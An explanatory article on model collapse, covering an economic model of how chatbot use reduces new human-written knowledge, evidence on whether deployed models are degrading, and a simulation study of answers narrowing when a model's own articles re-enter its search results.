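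Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it yourself uses up 0.3 of that value, leaving 0.7. If a chatbot is free and right 90% of the time, asking it is worth 0.9, so more people ask. Fewer people then write down anything new, the next model trains on more copied answers, and its accuracy falls. This continues until the model is right 70% of the time, when asking is worth the same as finding out yourself and the average person is no better off than before the chatbot existed.

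Even then, some people must keep finding things out. If copying is perfect and 5% of facts change with each new model, about 12% of the training text has to come from them. The required share of people is higher when models also publish text directly:

| Share of training text that models publish directly | Share of people who must find things out |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 60% | 31% |

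The result is less bleak if finding things out is harder for some people than for others, because those who find it hardest still benefit from asking. Making answers easy to check helps more. If checking an answer reduces the benefit by only 0.05, and people look it up themselves when it is wrong, the average benefit rises from 0.7 to 0.93 and what they write is correct. Links to reliable sources could therefore protect future training data as well as today's users.

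Le tested this part only in theory and simulation, without real users. Le also assumed that people choose whichever option benefits them more. Scientists and journalists often find things out because it is their job, so the supply of new knowledge also depends on who funds that work.

### Whether deployed models show collapse

The best models are still improving. In November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, beating the previous record of 169. This is strong evidence against late collapse, because a model whose output had drifted far from human language would be very unlikely to set such a record.

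It is much weaker evidence against early collapse, because better training methods could raise a model's problem-solving scores even as the model lost rare facts or variety. *SlopBench* (2026) counts repetitive patterns that tests of correctness miss, such as the same opening used for many texts. But repetitive writing can have causes other than collapse.

A better test would train the same model on web text from different years. Hugging Face came close in 2024, when it trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on each of 96 crawls. Phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "rich tapestry", had become much more common in the latest crawls, yet models trained on those crawls performed well. The researchers concluded that synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm, at least to small models. But the crawls differed in quality for reasons the researchers could not explain, and machine-written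 text was much rarer then. Visokay and colleagues estimated that it made up 7% of .com pages in early 2024. Repeating the experiment on 2026 crawls, and also testing the models' recall of rare facts and the variety of their output, would be much more informative.

Users' impressions are a poor substitute for such tests. Rzeczpospolita reported in November 2026 that rising expectations may explain some complaints. Users who remember better answers may also have been asking easier questions at the time. Even when a complaint is justified, it doesn't show whether synthetic training data caused the problem.

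### A similar loop without training

In *RAG Collapse*, Smith and Gregory Druck, both of Graphite, tested how readily a feedback loop through a chatbot's search tool narrows a model's answers. Because the loop runs through search, it needs no retraining. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with the help of a search.

They started with questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" and the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI search had cited in reply. A model answered each question ten times using those pages. The researchers then had it expand one or more of its answers into online articles, added these to its sources and asked again. They tried three versions of the loop. With GPT-5.2 Chat, the results were:

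| How the model's own articles entered | Rounds | Collapsed: questions comparing named things | Collapsed: other open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| They replaced every source each round | 10 | 88% | 91% |
| One replaced an original source each round | 20 | 88% | 95% |
| One joined a searchable collection each round | 30 | 77% | 75% |

For the first type of question, collapse meant that all ten answers named exactly the same people or things. For the second, it meant that every pair of answers the researchers compared said essentially the same thing. Across all the tests, including those of Gemini and Claude models, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. About 8% had met the definition before the model received any of its own articles, so the loop did not cause every case. In a control test without such articles, answers did not collapse.

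By the fifth round of the Twitch example, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. One streamer went from half the answers to all of them, while another who had often appeared no longer appeared in any. A single article written by the model itself could be enough to start this, because the models cited their own writing more often than its share of the sources would predict.

The simulations probably exaggerate the speed of the effect on the real web. Each article repeated an answer to the exact question the model would be asked next, and nobody published new human-written articles in the meantime. In the first two versions, the model also received its own articles without having to find them. Still, the conditions for the effect exist on the real web. A detector classified 43% of the pages ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 as wholly or partly AI-generated,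 although other models may have written many of them. This seems to conflict with Graphite's separate claim that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in ChatGPT.

RAG collapse happens faster than model collapse because an answer depends on a few pages instead of a huge training set. It is also easier to reverse. The model's parameters do not change, so removing the pages the model wrote or turning off the search tool should restore its earlier range of answers. But if people publish enough of the narrowed answers, developers may collect them as training data, and the next model could learn the same narrower range.
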